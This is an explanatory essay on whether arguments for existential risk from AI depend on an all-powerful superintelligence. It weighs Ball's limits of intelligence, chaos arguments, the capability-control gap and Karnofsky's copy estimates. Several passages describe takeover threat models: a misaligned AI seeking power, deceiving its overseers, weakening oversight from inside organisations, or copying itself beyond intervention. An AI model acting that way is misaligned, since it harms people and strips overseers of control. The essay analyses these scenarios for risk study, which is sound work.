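# Does the case for existential risk from AI need an all-powerful or highly probable superintelligence?

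## The argument for existential risk and the premises in dispute

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems will cause human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its own future. Field (2025) notes in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that leading AI laboratories and scientists have likened the danger to nuclear war, while many experts are sceptical of research on it. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Some critics object that the fear depends on imagining a machine that can do anything, or on assuming that such a machine will arrive. Whether they are right depends on what the argument assumes.

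### The main terms

An existential catastrophe can take the form of human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Disempowerment is a lasting loss of human control over what happens, and it could befall billions of people who go on living, perhaps comfortably. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats the two as separate endpoints. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) adds a collapse of civilization too severe to recover from, and *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses permanence to separate existential catastrophes from losses of control that people could eventually reverse. An argument that no machine could find and kill the last survivors in remote places bears on extinction but does not address disempowerment.

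Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can reason across many fields, as people do, instead of performing one kind of task. Writers differ on how capable it must be. The essay *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* requires human-level reasoning about all the hard sciences. Field, in his survey of 111 AI experts, defined AGI as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. Two people who doubt that AGI is coming may therefore have quite different systems in mind.

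The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the word "superintelligence" with his 2014 book of that name. He uses it to mean an AI much better than the best humans in practically every intellectual field. An AI could meet this definition without having unlimited power.

A misaligned AI pursues goals that conflict with what its makers or humanity want. It need not be malicious. Developers shape a modern system's behaviour through training rather than writing out its goals line by line. For example, they have people choose the better of two answers and adjust the system towards those choices. Good behaviour in training does not guarantee that the system will pursue the intended goals in situations its developers never tried.

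The argument that misalignment is dangerous draws on what Bostrom calls the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that certain intermediate goals will usually help an agent whatever its final goal is. An AI whose goal is to prove theorems, raise a company's sales or cure a disease would get further with more computing power and money, and it could not finish its work if it were switched off. Power is useful for nearly any goal, so a system could have reason to seek it even if no one intended that.

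The thesis that power is generally useful does not by itself imply a catastrophe. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* acknowledges that the case for extinction needs a stronger claim, that a wide range of goals would favour killing all humans if the opportunity arose. It argues that people could interfere with an AI's plans and use resources that it could put to other ends, so an AI that placed no value on human welfare would kill them if it had a sufficiently easy and reliable way to do so. A reader can accept the original thesis and still reject this further claim. Only 21% of the experts Field surveyed had heard of instrumental convergence, so many experts may not have considered either claim under its usual name.

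### Two premises and four survival stories

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), reduce the case to two premises:

1. AI systems will become extremely powerful.
2. If AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity.

The conclusion follows from the two premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them. Whether the premises are true depends largely on what "extremely powerful" and "destroy" mean.

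By "extremely powerful" Cappelen and colleagues mean having the kind of capabilities required to threaten humanity's survival. An AI could meet this threshold and still be unable to do many things. It need not even be superintelligent, since they allow that millions of human-level systems in charge of much of the economy and its weapons could be enough. But when they argue that human oversight would eventually fail, they write of "arbitrarily powerful" AI and of a potentially unlimited ability to improve, which goes well beyond the threshold. The objection that the case assumes omnipotence has some force against that part of their paper, but not against the two premises as they define them.

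Cappelen and colleagues use "destroy" to cover extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so deep that people can no longer make meaningful choices. They exclude a world in which AI holds political control but people keep a good deal of freedom in their personal lives. Humanity would still be disempowered in that world, because it would no longer decide as a whole what happens to it. Their argument therefore uses a stricter definition of catastrophe than an argument about disempowerment would, and they point out that a stricter definition makes doom less probable.

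A survival story, in their vocabulary, is a way in which humanity could escape destruction because one of the premises turns out to be false. They discuss four:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers prevent anyone from building extremely powerful AI.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would lead to it.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
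- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable any extremely powerful AI that has the goal of destroying humanity.

A technical plateau or a ban would make the premise about capability false. Alignment or oversight would make the premise about destruction false even if very capable AI exists. Alignment here requires only that the AI have no interest in destroying humanity, not that it care about human morality.

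Cappelen and colleagues raise difficulties for all four. On alignment, they expect AI and people to compete for scarce resources and for control, and they expect companies to want AI workers that advance their own interests against those of other firms. Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, replies that they have not shown that extremely powerful AI would enter into destructive conflict with humanity. This is a real gap in their argument, since conflicts of interest are common among people, companies and states, and most end well short of annihilation. In reply, Cappelen and colleagues doubt that humanity could deter AI vastly more powerful than itself, and add that over thousands of years even nation-states run a serious risk of causing an extinction-level catastrophe. This defence depends on a large difference in power and a very long horizon, so it gives less support to a claim about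 the coming decades.

Another commentary, *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), observes that in the four stories a decision-maker starts from humanity's destruction and asks what might prevent it, whereas in most debates people start from humanity's survival and ask what might end it. This reversal is useful because it requires sceptics to say which story they are relying on, but it provides no evidence for either premise.

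### How much power, how fast, how likely

The dispute involves three questions about very capable AI, meaning one or more systems capable enough to threaten humanity's survival or control. The questions are how much power AI would need to cause an existential catastrophe, how quickly it would have to gain that power, and how likely anyone is to build such AI at all. People often answer one of these questions while believing they have answered another.

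Versions of the argument differ in their assumptions about AI's power, speed, timing and probability. Cappelen and colleagues require AI to be powerful enough to threaten humanity's survival, assume no particular speed, and consider a period of a few thousand years. They state as premises that AI "will" become extremely powerful and "will" destroy humanity, but they estimate the risk by assigning a probability to each survival story, so the danger can be serious even if neither premise is certain.

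*An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* claims far more. In outline, it argues that early general AI will not value human survival by default, that it will have reason to kill everyone if it can, that developers will quickly scale it up until it can, and that breakthroughs in alignment or global coordination will very probably not come in time. It concludes that early general AI will very likely kill all humans, and its author expects this within five years of the technology's invention. Evidence that AI will improve slowly would seriously weaken this argument but have little effect on one that allows thousands of years.

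### Credence and chance

The third question, about likelihood, could refer to either credence (how likely someone thinks an event is) or chance (how likely the event actually is). People's actions can change the chance.

Suppose a driver thinks her worn brakes have a one-in-ten chance of failing this winter. A friend who knows about cars tells her that brakes in that state usually last, so she lowers her estimate to one in fifty. Her credence has fallen, but the brakes are as worn as before. If a mechanic then fits new pads, the chance of failure falls by the same amount whether or not she knows about the repair.

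The friend may be right, in which case the driver's new figure is closer to the truth and the danger was small all along. Similarly, someone who doubts that very capable AI will ever exist has a high credence in a technical plateau. If scientific barriers really do stand in the way, the chance of catastrophe is low, but the doubt does not itself lower that chance, whereas a ban that worked would. The two responses are easy to confuse because both target the premise about capability. Doubt can affect the chance only through what people do as a result, for example if investors withdraw their money or governments neglect precautions.

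Authors do not always make clear whether their published figures are chances or credences. Cappelen and colleagues write of the chance that each survival story succeeds, but Svarc calls the same numbers credences.

### Which premises divide the two sides

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the points on which AI optimists and pessimists disagree. They studied episodes from April 2018 to March 2026 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews whose guests have included many prominent AI researchers and executives. Language models summarized what each guest said about the effects of AI, and then extracted each conclusion and its premises, including unstated ones. Two models, DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude, did each task independently, and a third, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compared their work and decided the final result.

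The procedure yielded 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. Koçak and colleagues paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one, except those from the same speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs. The models classified 7,526 of these pairs (82%) as conclusions that one person could not hold at once, compared with 37% of pairs about employment and 26% about human relationships. By this measure, opponents on existential risk usually contradict each other rather than simply discuss different things. The large number of pairs is somewhat misleading, however, because each conclusion appears in dozens of them. The pairs draw on only 193 conclusions, all from guests of a single programme.

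The human check covered only part of this procedure. Two doctoral students compared 200 extracted chains of reasoning with the 30 summaries the models had drawn them from. Both accepted 196 without reservation, and neither found any invented content. This is good evidence for the extraction step, but the check did not test the summaries themselves, which language models had also written, or the verdicts on contradiction. For those verdicts, Koçak and colleagues report only that all three models agreed on 86.4% of the pairs, and models can make the same mistakes.

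In the contradictory pairs, the models then found the premises that clashed and sorted them into five types. The table compares each type's share of "root" disagreements (those that don't depend on another disagreement) with the share expected if clashes occurred in proportion to how often each type of premise appears in the arguments.

| Type of premise | Example from the interviews, paraphrased | Expected share | Share of root disagreements |
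|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Well-behaved AI systems can be used against rogue ones | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | Superintelligence will emerge gradually | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current or past fact | No complex software has stayed free of bugs indefinitely | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgement | Extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definition | Permanent control of superintelligence amounts to a perpetual safety machine | about 5.5% | about 4% |

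About two-thirds of the root disagreements are over causal claims or forecasts. The two sides seldom disagree about the present state of the technology, and they disagree about values less often than expected. One objection is that a study of transcripts would miss values that speakers leave unsaid. Koçak and colleagues answer that their method recovers unstated premises, and that an earlier project in which opposing experts argued with each other for months also traced the dispute to forecasts and causal models.

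The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun regards catastrophic risks as overstated, while Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of superintelligence. They differ over whether AI will advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, whether many good AI systems could contain a rogue one, and whether humanity's record of finding countermeasures to new technologies applies to a failure that allows no second attempt.

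Koçak and colleagues also grouped the arguments on each side by the mechanism they describe. The most common pessimistic argument, made by 12 speakers, was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans. The most common optimistic argument, made by 10 speakers, was that no credible near-term path to superintelligence exists. This second argument concerns only how likely superintelligence is in the near term, so it could be correct and someone could still build such a system a century from now.

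## What "all-powerful" would mean and what limits intelligence

Some sceptics expect superintelligence to arrive but think humanity would be safe, because they doubt that intelligence alone could overcome every obstacle to defeating humanity. They start by distinguishing superintelligence from two much stronger ideas, omniscience and omnipotence. An omniscient AI would know everything, including the future. An omnipotent, or all-powerful, AI could bring about anything physically possible, regardless of resources, time or resistance. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires neither, so a superintelligent AI could be ignorant of many things and fail at many others.

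The physicist Michael Nielsen thinks an AI could be immensely more capable than people at almost everything and still fall vastly short of knowing everything. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), he writes that even a superintelligence could not break the laws of physics or prove that two and two make five. He thinks it would probably also have trouble with certain problems whose solutions are easy to check but very hard to find. He takes the existential risk seriously despite these limits.

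### Ball's case against a takeover

The AI policy writer Dean Ball sets out the sceptical argument in *2023*, a 2026 essay named after the year he formed his views. He defines intelligence as the ability to find patterns in data, so one observer is smarter than another if it finds a better pattern or finds it sooner. By that measure, he is sure that people will build machines smarter than themselves, and he strongly suspects that they will do so within a decade. But he rejects the assumption that a machine is limited only by its intelligence, so that a sufficiently intelligent one could do anything. He admits that few people in AI safety would state the assumption so baldly, but he accuses them of being vague about how a superintelligence would do what they fear.

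Ball first separates intelligence from knowledge. He writes that Aristotle was surely more intelligent than he is, but that he would get a better mark than Aristotle in a biology exam. He then imagines Aristotle raising a baby with an IQ of 1,000 in ancient Greece, and doubts that the child would work out all of modern science within a few decades. In *It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously*, a reply to Ball, the blogger alont agrees about the baby but considers it a poor comparison, because an AI would start with much of humanity's recorded knowledge.

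Ball's next premise is that intelligence cannot always predict what will happen. The scientist Stephen Wolfram uses the term "computational irreducibility" for processes that have no shortcut, so the only way to learn the outcome is to work through every step. Ball gives the example of a planet with mountains but no water, which is about to acquire an atmosphere and rain. He asks a superintelligence to map exactly where every river, lake and ocean will lie in 50 years. He thinks no calculation could produce the answer before the water had actually settled, so the AI would have to wait and see. Cells, ecosystems and economies are also complex systems, and Ball expects an AI to face the same difficulty with them.

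The example is persuasive partly because Ball asks for exact positions. An engineer who only wanted to know which valleys were likely to flood could learn a good deal from the map, since water runs downhill. If she wanted a river somewhere else, she could dig a channel. A prediction can also take less time than the process it predicts, even when that process is irreducible. Weather forecasters simulate the coming days step by step and finish well before those days arrive. Their forecasts fail at longer ranges because small errors grow, which is a separate limit from irreducibility.

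Ball's third constraint is the need for experiments. People usually improve their understanding of the world by trying ideas out, in laboratories or in new companies, and thinking harder can't entirely save the time and money this takes. Nielsen argues that even with a perfect theory of physics and unlimited computing power, nobody could deduce that human bodies use DNA, because that depends on accidents of evolutionary history that someone has to observe. But he also argues that thought alone can achieve a lot where people already have a very accurate theory, as it did when mathematicians discovered public-key cryptography (a method of sending secret messages without first sharing a secret key). So the need for experiments will slow an AI down much more in medicine than in code-breaking. Ball wants automated laboratories that run thousands of experiments at once, which would also ease the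 constraint for any AI that could use them.

Finally, Ball argues that much knowledge is dispersed and that some of it is not written down anywhere. His example is the chipmaker TSMC. Taiwanese law forbids publishing some of what the company knows, and no single employee could explain the rest, because it exists only in the way thousands of people work together. The economist Friedrich Hayek made the classic version of this argument about whole economies.

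Ball concludes from these premises that a misaligned AI would fail to take over the world even if it wanted to and nobody had built any safeguards against it. It would need capital, and it would have to deal with complex systems that it could not predict, obtain knowledge that people deliberately hide, and get past many procedures that involve human oversight. Ball's high confidence that AI is "highly unlikely" to cause an existential catastrophe rests on the combination of these obstacles, and he does not claim that any one of them is decisive.

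### The falling apple and the nanomachines

Ball takes his two examples of exaggerated claims from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known advocates of the view that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. According to Ball, Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence could infer the theory of relativity from a few film frames of a falling apple.

The claim comes from Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message*, a 2008 short story with commentary. In the story, stars begin to flicker in a pattern that turns out to be a series of pictures from another universe. Humanity, with an average IQ of 140, has ten years to study each picture, and by the third it has a good though incomplete theory of how objects move in the senders' world. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in his observations. He adds that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam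 would have thought of general relativity by the third frame as "a hypothesis under direct consideration", though perhaps not as its leading theory.

Thinking of a theory is much easier than establishing it, and Ball's paraphrase doesn't distinguish the two. Yudkowsky also accepts a limit to what anyone can learn from data. On average, one bit of information (a single yes-or-no answer) cannot eliminate more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how probable they are. He objects to people who hear that a limit exists and assume that it must lie close to human performance. The summary that accompanied the forum LessWrong's rerun of *That Alien Message* makes the more modest claim that a huge team of scientists could work out something like Galileo's law of falling bodies from one or two frames.

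Even so, three frames of an apple contain very little evidence for relativity. titotal, a computational physicist, explains why in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity*. Newton's theory implies that two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of less than three trillionths of a newton, while a gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. On film the apples simply fall side by side, which looks like evidence against mutual attraction. An AI that had seen nothing else could explain the fall equally well by supposing that the ground pulls on everything, or that the camera is aboard an accelerating spaceship. Henry Cavendish needed a purpose-built apparatus with a 160-kilogram ball to measure gravity between objects in a laboratory, and the evidence that favoured Einstein over Newton came from precise astronomy. titotal also shows readers a picture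 of an apple and one of some grass, and later reveals that both are computer graphics made without any simulation of gravity.

This convincingly refutes the claim that an AI could establish relativity from the film, which is how titotal reads the passage. It is a weaker objection to the claim that the AI would think of relativity. Neither claim matters much to an actual takeover, since an AI trained on human writing can read about relativity in a textbook. titotal accepts that any real system would have more evidence than the one in the thought experiment.

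Ball objects more strongly to Yudkowsky's claim about nanotechnology, the engineering of machines at the scale of molecules. An early version of the claim appears at the end of *That Alien Message*, where humanity turns out to be living in a simulation run by slow-witted aliens. People break into the aliens' computer network and send designs to laboratories that make the equivalent of proteins. They pay an unsuspecting alien to mix the contents of some vials, which assemble themselves into tiny machines that build better machines. This takes three days of the aliens' time. Ball notes that Yudkowsky used a similar scenario in an opinion piece for *Time* magazine, with an AI in humanity's place.

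The episode is meant to show how a mind with no body could act on the physical world through other people's laboratories and hands, and how little warning its targets might have. But the speed depends on two generous assumptions. The first is that three alien days are half a billion years for the humans, so they have more than 160 million years to think for every day that passes outside. By comparison, alont estimates that 10,000 copies of an AI, each thinking ten times as fast as a person, would do about 274 years' worth of work in a day. The second is that the designs work without a long series of failed trials. The humans do learn from the aliens' published experiments, and they use calculation to work out how proteins fold, but nothing they order from the laboratories goes wrong. Ball has good reason to doubt this. He says he would support banning AI development too if he believed that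 an AI could master nanotechnology more or less overnight.

### Chaos and the limits of prediction

Chaos theory offers a more exact version of Ball's point about unpredictable systems. A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially, so that nearly identical starting states soon lead to quite different results. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson use chaos to show that some predictions are impossible for any intelligence. They define superintelligence far more generously than Bostrom does, as a mind with as much reasoning power, memory and computing power as one likes, limited only by the laws of physics. Any limit on such a mind therefore also applies to less capable ones.

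In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace made famous the idea that a sufficiently great intelligence could calculate the future from the present. It would need perfect knowledge of the present, which nobody can have. In weather forecasting, where that knowledge is incomplete, detailed simulations work well for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess based on historical averages for the same place.

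Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, simplifies the game to a ball that bounces without friction between three round disks, each with a radius of 2 cm and at least 5 cm from the others. Suppose two balls set off on parallel paths a tiny distance apart. They hit the first disk at slightly different points, and because its edge is curved, they bounce off in slightly different directions. The gap between them widens until they reach the next disk. Heninger calculates that each bounce multiplies the gap by at least twice the distance between the disks divided by their radius, which is 2 × 5 ÷ 2 = 5. After N bounces, an error in the ball's starting position has therefore grown by a factor of at least 5^N. The table starts from an error the size of an atom.

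| Bounces | Minimum error in the ball's position |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 nanometres |
| 4 | 63 nanometres |
| 8 | 0.04 millimetres |
| 12 | 2.4 centimetres |

By the twelfth bounce, the error is larger than a disk's radius, so a ball that should hit the middle of a disk could miss it.

More thinking does not help, because the calculation is simple geometry and the player cannot work out the ball's exact starting position by reasoning. Better instruments help only a little. If a player knew the starting position to a thousandth of a millimetre, the error would grow to the size of a disk after six or seven bounces. Measuring 10,000 times more precisely, down to the width of an atom, would add only about six more bounces. Beyond that point quantum mechanics sets a limit, because fixing the ball's position more exactly makes its velocity less certain.

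Forecasters can often predict a chaotic system's average behaviour, as they do for the weather using climate records, and Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence could find patterns that people have missed. They also think chaos probably makes some human behaviour unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate. Their *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) describes the kind of plot this rules out. An AI says something that slightly alters its listener's tone of voice in the next conversation, and a chain of events too complicated for any human to follow ends with factories that can kill everyone. They add that they know this story only by word of mouth, and that few people's worries about AI depend on it.

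### Steering without predicting

An example in Heninger's own essay supports a reply. Professional pinball players catch the ball with the flippers and send it up ramps that bring it back, which earns high scores and keeps the ball away from the chaotic part of the table. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the essay concluded that unpredictability puts no obvious limit on skill, because a player can control a system without being able to predict it far ahead. The critic also cites the tokamak, a fusion reactor that uses magnets to hold a hot, chaotic gas in place. Its control system is not especially clever, but it corrects disturbances before they grow. The critic lists ways to get a high pinball score without playing well, such as moving the ball with a magnet or opening the machine and reprogramming it.

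This is a good answer to anyone who argues directly from "unpredictable" to "uncontrollable", and AI Impacts concedes in its work on chaos in the human brain that people might be controllable even if they are not predictable. But a controller has to keep watching and correcting, and people, unlike a gas, can cut off contact or fight back. A reader commenting on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that opponents who react quickly could undo a cleverer adversary's interference, especially if they based some decisions on random numbers the adversary could not influence. To succeed, the adversary would have to disable them or act without their noticing. How well it could do that depends on its speed, access and resources as much as on its intelligence.

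*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* points out that the simplest version of the chaos argument applies equally to humans. If chaotic systems are common and nobody can predict them, humans should be unable to carry out ambitious plans. Humans do carry out such plans, so the world must contain plenty of regularities to exploit. Chaos would protect humanity from a superintelligence only if people had already found nearly all of these regularities, and anyone who expects science to keep advancing must believe they have not.

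Human defenders would also have trouble predicting what a superintelligence would do. Their advantage is that a long plan can fail at any step, so they might need to block only one step to stop it. But they would have to stop every serious attempt.

AI Impacts acknowledges that its argument has limits. It is hard to prove that most systems people care about are chaotic, engineers can sometimes remove the chaos or make it irrelevant, and it is sometimes possible to choose which pattern of chaotic motion occurs. The researchers Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman claim that humans using narrow AI (systems built for particular tasks) could compete with a superintelligence, because superior intelligence matters less for long-term goals. AI Impacts thinks this is unlikely, because people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable, and intelligence gives some advantage even where there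 is chaos. That advantage may be smaller than one would expect, but the argument does not show that it is close to zero.

### The missing premise

Even if Ball is right about every limit he describes, he has shown only that a superintelligence would not be all-powerful. To conclude that humanity would be safe from it, he also needs the premise that disempowering humanity would take more than a superintelligence could achieve within those limits. Agents with limited abilities can still succeed at large aims, since generals who could not predict next month's weather have conquered whole countries.

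A reader commenting on Ball's essay argues that predicting every river on a planet is far harder than anything a takeover would require, and points out that the takeover in *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast written as a story, relies on politics, industrial construction and biological weapons. The reader accepts that AI is unlikely to take over if it cannot do all the work an economy depends on, including building the machines that make advanced chips, because it could not keep itself running afterwards. But humans do that work without extraordinary foresight. Ball's examples of impossible predictions do not show how much capability a takeover would need.

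His four obstacles come closer, because they describe what an AI would actually have to do. alont answers them one at a time:

- On capital, alont cites Truth Terminal, an AI agent whose cryptocurrency holdings passed a million dollars after it promoted a token on social media. This suggests that raising money is possible for an AI, though a million dollars would not go far towards a chip factory or an army.
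- On complex systems, alont replies that an AI needs only to handle them better than humanity does, and that a superintelligence would do so by definition. The definition does not say how much better, however, or whether the difference would be enough to win.
- On hidden knowledge, alont points to the Soviet spies who penetrated the Manhattan Project, and to nine TSMC engineers who photographed confidential diagrams of the company's chipmaking process. Photographs would not capture the unwritten know-how that Ball has in mind. But an AI might not need to possess it, just as the companies that buy TSMC's chips do not need to know how to make them.
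- On human oversight, alont expects a superintelligence to deceive the people in its way, who might not even know that they were dealing with one. This assumes a great deal about how persuasive it would be and how badly its overseers would communicate with each other.

Some of these replies are weak, but Ball's reliance on the combination of obstacles also has problems. An AI with a 50% chance of getting past each of four independent obstacles would have about a 6% chance of getting past them all. With an 80% chance at each, it would have about a 41% chance. Ball gives no such estimates, and his obstacles are not independent. Money can buy expertise and access, and an AI that had gained influence within an organization could weaken the oversight there. It might also try more than once, or find a route that avoided an obstacle. The combination does make a sudden takeover by a newly built system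 much harder than the nanotechnology story suggests, but it does not establish that takeover is highly unlikely in general. That depends on how hard the obstacles are to overcome, and Ball mostly argues that they exist.

The obstacles Ball describes may also get lower. In the discussion of Heninger's essay, one participant pointed out that even an infinitely intelligent Go player would lose to an average one who began with enough extra stones. Humanity has a similar head start, since it owns the factories, the weapons and the institutions. Another participant replied that people who aren't worried are trying to give AI as many stones as they can. Ball himself imagines a future in which Claude 10, a descendant of Anthropic's present AI model, outperforms most people at most computer work and is so embedded in infrastructure and large organizations that life without it is hard to picture. He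 asks how much harder it would then be to align Claude 11, whose training data would show how dependent people had become. He raises this as a problem for alignment, but it could also lower his obstacles, because a system in that position would already have access to capital and inside knowledge and might be doing some of the overseeing.

Ball expects malicious use of AI to be lethal in some cases and possibly catastrophic, and he says he does not know what AI will do to employment. He also thinks developers will probably keep producing misaligned systems. But he thinks people can muddle through alignment, improving it gradually without ever quite solving it, and he rejects Yudkowsky's view that they must get it right on the first try. His confidence rests partly on his belief that intelligence has limits. alont objects that people can learn from a failure only if they can still correct it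 afterwards, and a sufficiently capable misaligned system could prevent that.

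## How much capability it takes to disempower humanity

The capability an AI would need to take control from humanity depends on how much resistance people could put up, which changes over time. Suppose software runs the pumps at a city's waterworks, and a dozen engineers know how to run them by hand. If the software misbehaves, the engineers can switch it off and keep the water running. Ten years later the engineers have retired, and nobody has learned to do their job. The software is no more capable than before, but switching it off would now leave the city without water, so the managers would hesitate to do it.

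*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes the same relationship with a formula for the "capability–control gap":

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI(t) stands for what AI systems can do at time t that has serious consequences, and C_control(t) for the ability of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, monitor, restrict and interrupt those systems. The gap between them can grow because AI improves or because people lose some ability to control it. The two quantities have no common unit, so the formula cannot produce a number. A growing gap is not always dangerous, since the safeguards may have been stronger than necessary, and a gap may already be too large even if it isn't growing.

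People can lose their ability to resist through neglect, as at the waterworks, or by choosing to give AI more to do. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky expects companies to create huge numbers of AI systems because it will be profitable. He thinks these systems may take part in high-level business decisions and operate cars, robots and military drones. An AI that already operates military drones would not need to be capable of seizing them.

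### Extinction and disempowerment

Humans have disempowered chimpanzees without exterminating them. Chimpanzees survive where people let them, and they don't get to choose where. An AI could put humanity in a similar position by controlling a limited number of things that everyone depends on. To cause extinction, however, it would have to leave no survivors. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of the world's eight billion people would leave 800,000 alive.

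*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* therefore sets a higher standard for predictions of extinction. Anyone who makes one has to explain why the harm would spread worldwide, why attempts to stop it would fail, and why no group of survivors would adapt and recover. Disempowerment can take fewer steps: AI acquires authority over important decisions, people lose their influence, and then they lose any realistic way to regain it. These steps are not automatic either, because people who delegate a decision can keep the right to take it back.

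The two outcomes also require different abilities. An AI that ruled over people would have to keep watching them, bargaining with them or coercing them. An AI that killed them would avoid this, but it would have to keep itself running without human help, unless it did not care about its own survival.

Disempowerment could still lead to extinction later. The AI researchers Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, point out that people need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food and a narrow range of temperatures, whereas machines can work under the ocean, in space and on Mars. Most possible states of the Earth would kill people, so an unstoppable system that transformed the planet without regard for them would probably kill them as a side effect. But an AI that people had designed and trained to serve them would not change the planet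 at random, and Critch and Krueger accept that enough care might keep conditions survivable. Their argument does show that an AI already in control would not need a weapon that could kill everyone at once, because nobody could interrupt a slower process.

### Four accounts of a dangerous AI

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) centres on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in power large enough to prevail over all rivals combined. Either a country or an AI could have one, and the holder can be far from all-powerful as long as its rivals are weaker still. An AI with this advantage could defeat humanity by definition, so Bostrom has to show separately how an AI would get it, and for that he relies on superintelligence. As Karnofsky summarizes it, Bostrom imagines a system that can redesign itself, hack computers across the world, manipulate people, make a fortune, invent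 cheap and overwhelming weapons, and avoid any takeover attempt that humans might detect and stop.

Critch and Krueger deliberately avoid starting from superintelligence, because they think an AI could threaten humanity's survival with only some of the abilities that the word implies. They call an AI system "prepotent" if its use would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through farming and industry, and if nobody could then stop or reverse the change, even with every living person in agreement. People might still be able to steer the change. A system can become prepotent after its release, for example by acquiring an ability it lacked. Critch and Krueger keep "unstoppable" apart from "unsurvivable", so a prepotent AI may leave humanity alive. They name three capabilities, any one of which might be enough:

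- Technological autonomy is the ability to do research and engineering better than the world's top scientists, engineers and industry professionals combined. An AI that had it could build prepotent systems, or expand its own industry until people were as helpless against it as wild animals are against ours.
- Replication speed matters if an AI can copy itself and use up resources too quickly for people to intervene. A virus can kill a large animal in this way without being more intelligent than its host in any ordinary sense. It only has to get past the immune system.
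- Social skill could let an AI manipulate whole nations into giving up control of their resources, suddenly or little by little. Critch and Krueger's example is the Holocaust, which they attribute in large part to the words of one man at a time of political unrest.

These examples support the claim that an AI could be dangerous without being better than people at everything, but they do not show that prepotence would be easy to reach. Technological autonomy would be very hard to achieve, since it means outperforming a whole profession rather than its best member. A virus makes its copies from material in the host's cells. Software can copy itself in seconds, but each copy needs a computer to run on, and people operate the factories that make computers. Hitler won over a nation, but a coalition of other nations defeated him, so an AI would need more social skill than he had, or other advantages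 as well.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes dangerous systems as having three properties. The first is advanced capability, meaning that they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as science, engineering, persuasion, or military and political strategy. The second is that they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. The third is strategic awareness, meaning that their plans are based on a model of the world that includes a reasonably accurate idea of what they could gain from having power over people. A chess program plans but lacks strategic awareness because it models only the board, while a program that predicts the shapes of proteins may be better than any biologist at that task but makes no plans.

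Carlsmith requires systems to outperform humans at only some tasks, so they can fall well short of superintelligence. Planning and strategic awareness explain why such a system might seek power, and advanced capability gives it some means of doing so. This doesn't guarantee success, since even the best human strategist would have trouble conquering the world. Carlsmith therefore treats the claim that these systems would gain enough power to disempower humanity as a further step with its own probability.

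### How many copies could run

In the fourth account, no single system has to be much cleverer than a person. Karnofsky asks what would happen if AI systems with roughly human abilities outnumbered people or had more resources. He starts from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that estimates the computation needed to train a human-level AI and to run one. He assumes that the first such system arrives around 2036 and can do anything a person could do working remotely from a computer. He concludes that, with the same amount of computation used to train the system, its developer could run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

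If training takes C units of computation and one copy uses r units in a year, the same amount of computation can run C ÷ r copies for a year. For example, suppose, in round numbers, that training takes 10^30 operations and a copy performs 10^14 operations per second. The training computation is then enough to run one copy for 10^16 seconds. A year has about 3.16 × 10^7 seconds, so the developer could run about 320 million copies for a year.

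The size of this workforce is the main reason to take the argument seriously. Karnofsky says it would be more than a thousand times as large as the staff of Intel or Google, more than a hundred times as large as the American armed forces including reserves, and equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. He expects it to keep growing, because the copies could earn money to rent more computers and could research ways to run themselves more cheaply.

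The result depends heavily on the ratio of C to r. If each copy needed a hundred times as much computation to do a person's work, the illustrative figure would fall from 320 million to about 3 million. The division gives a total amount of work, so the number of copies that could run at once also depends on how long the training took. A developer that had trained its system in three months would have enough computers to run nearly 1.3 billion copies at once, provided the same machines were suited to both training and running it. Karnofsky also thinks a later arrival date would make the numbers larger. It is harder to say what hundreds of millions of remote workers would achieve. They could write software or trade on financial markets straight away, but there are not enough laboratories for them all to run experiments.

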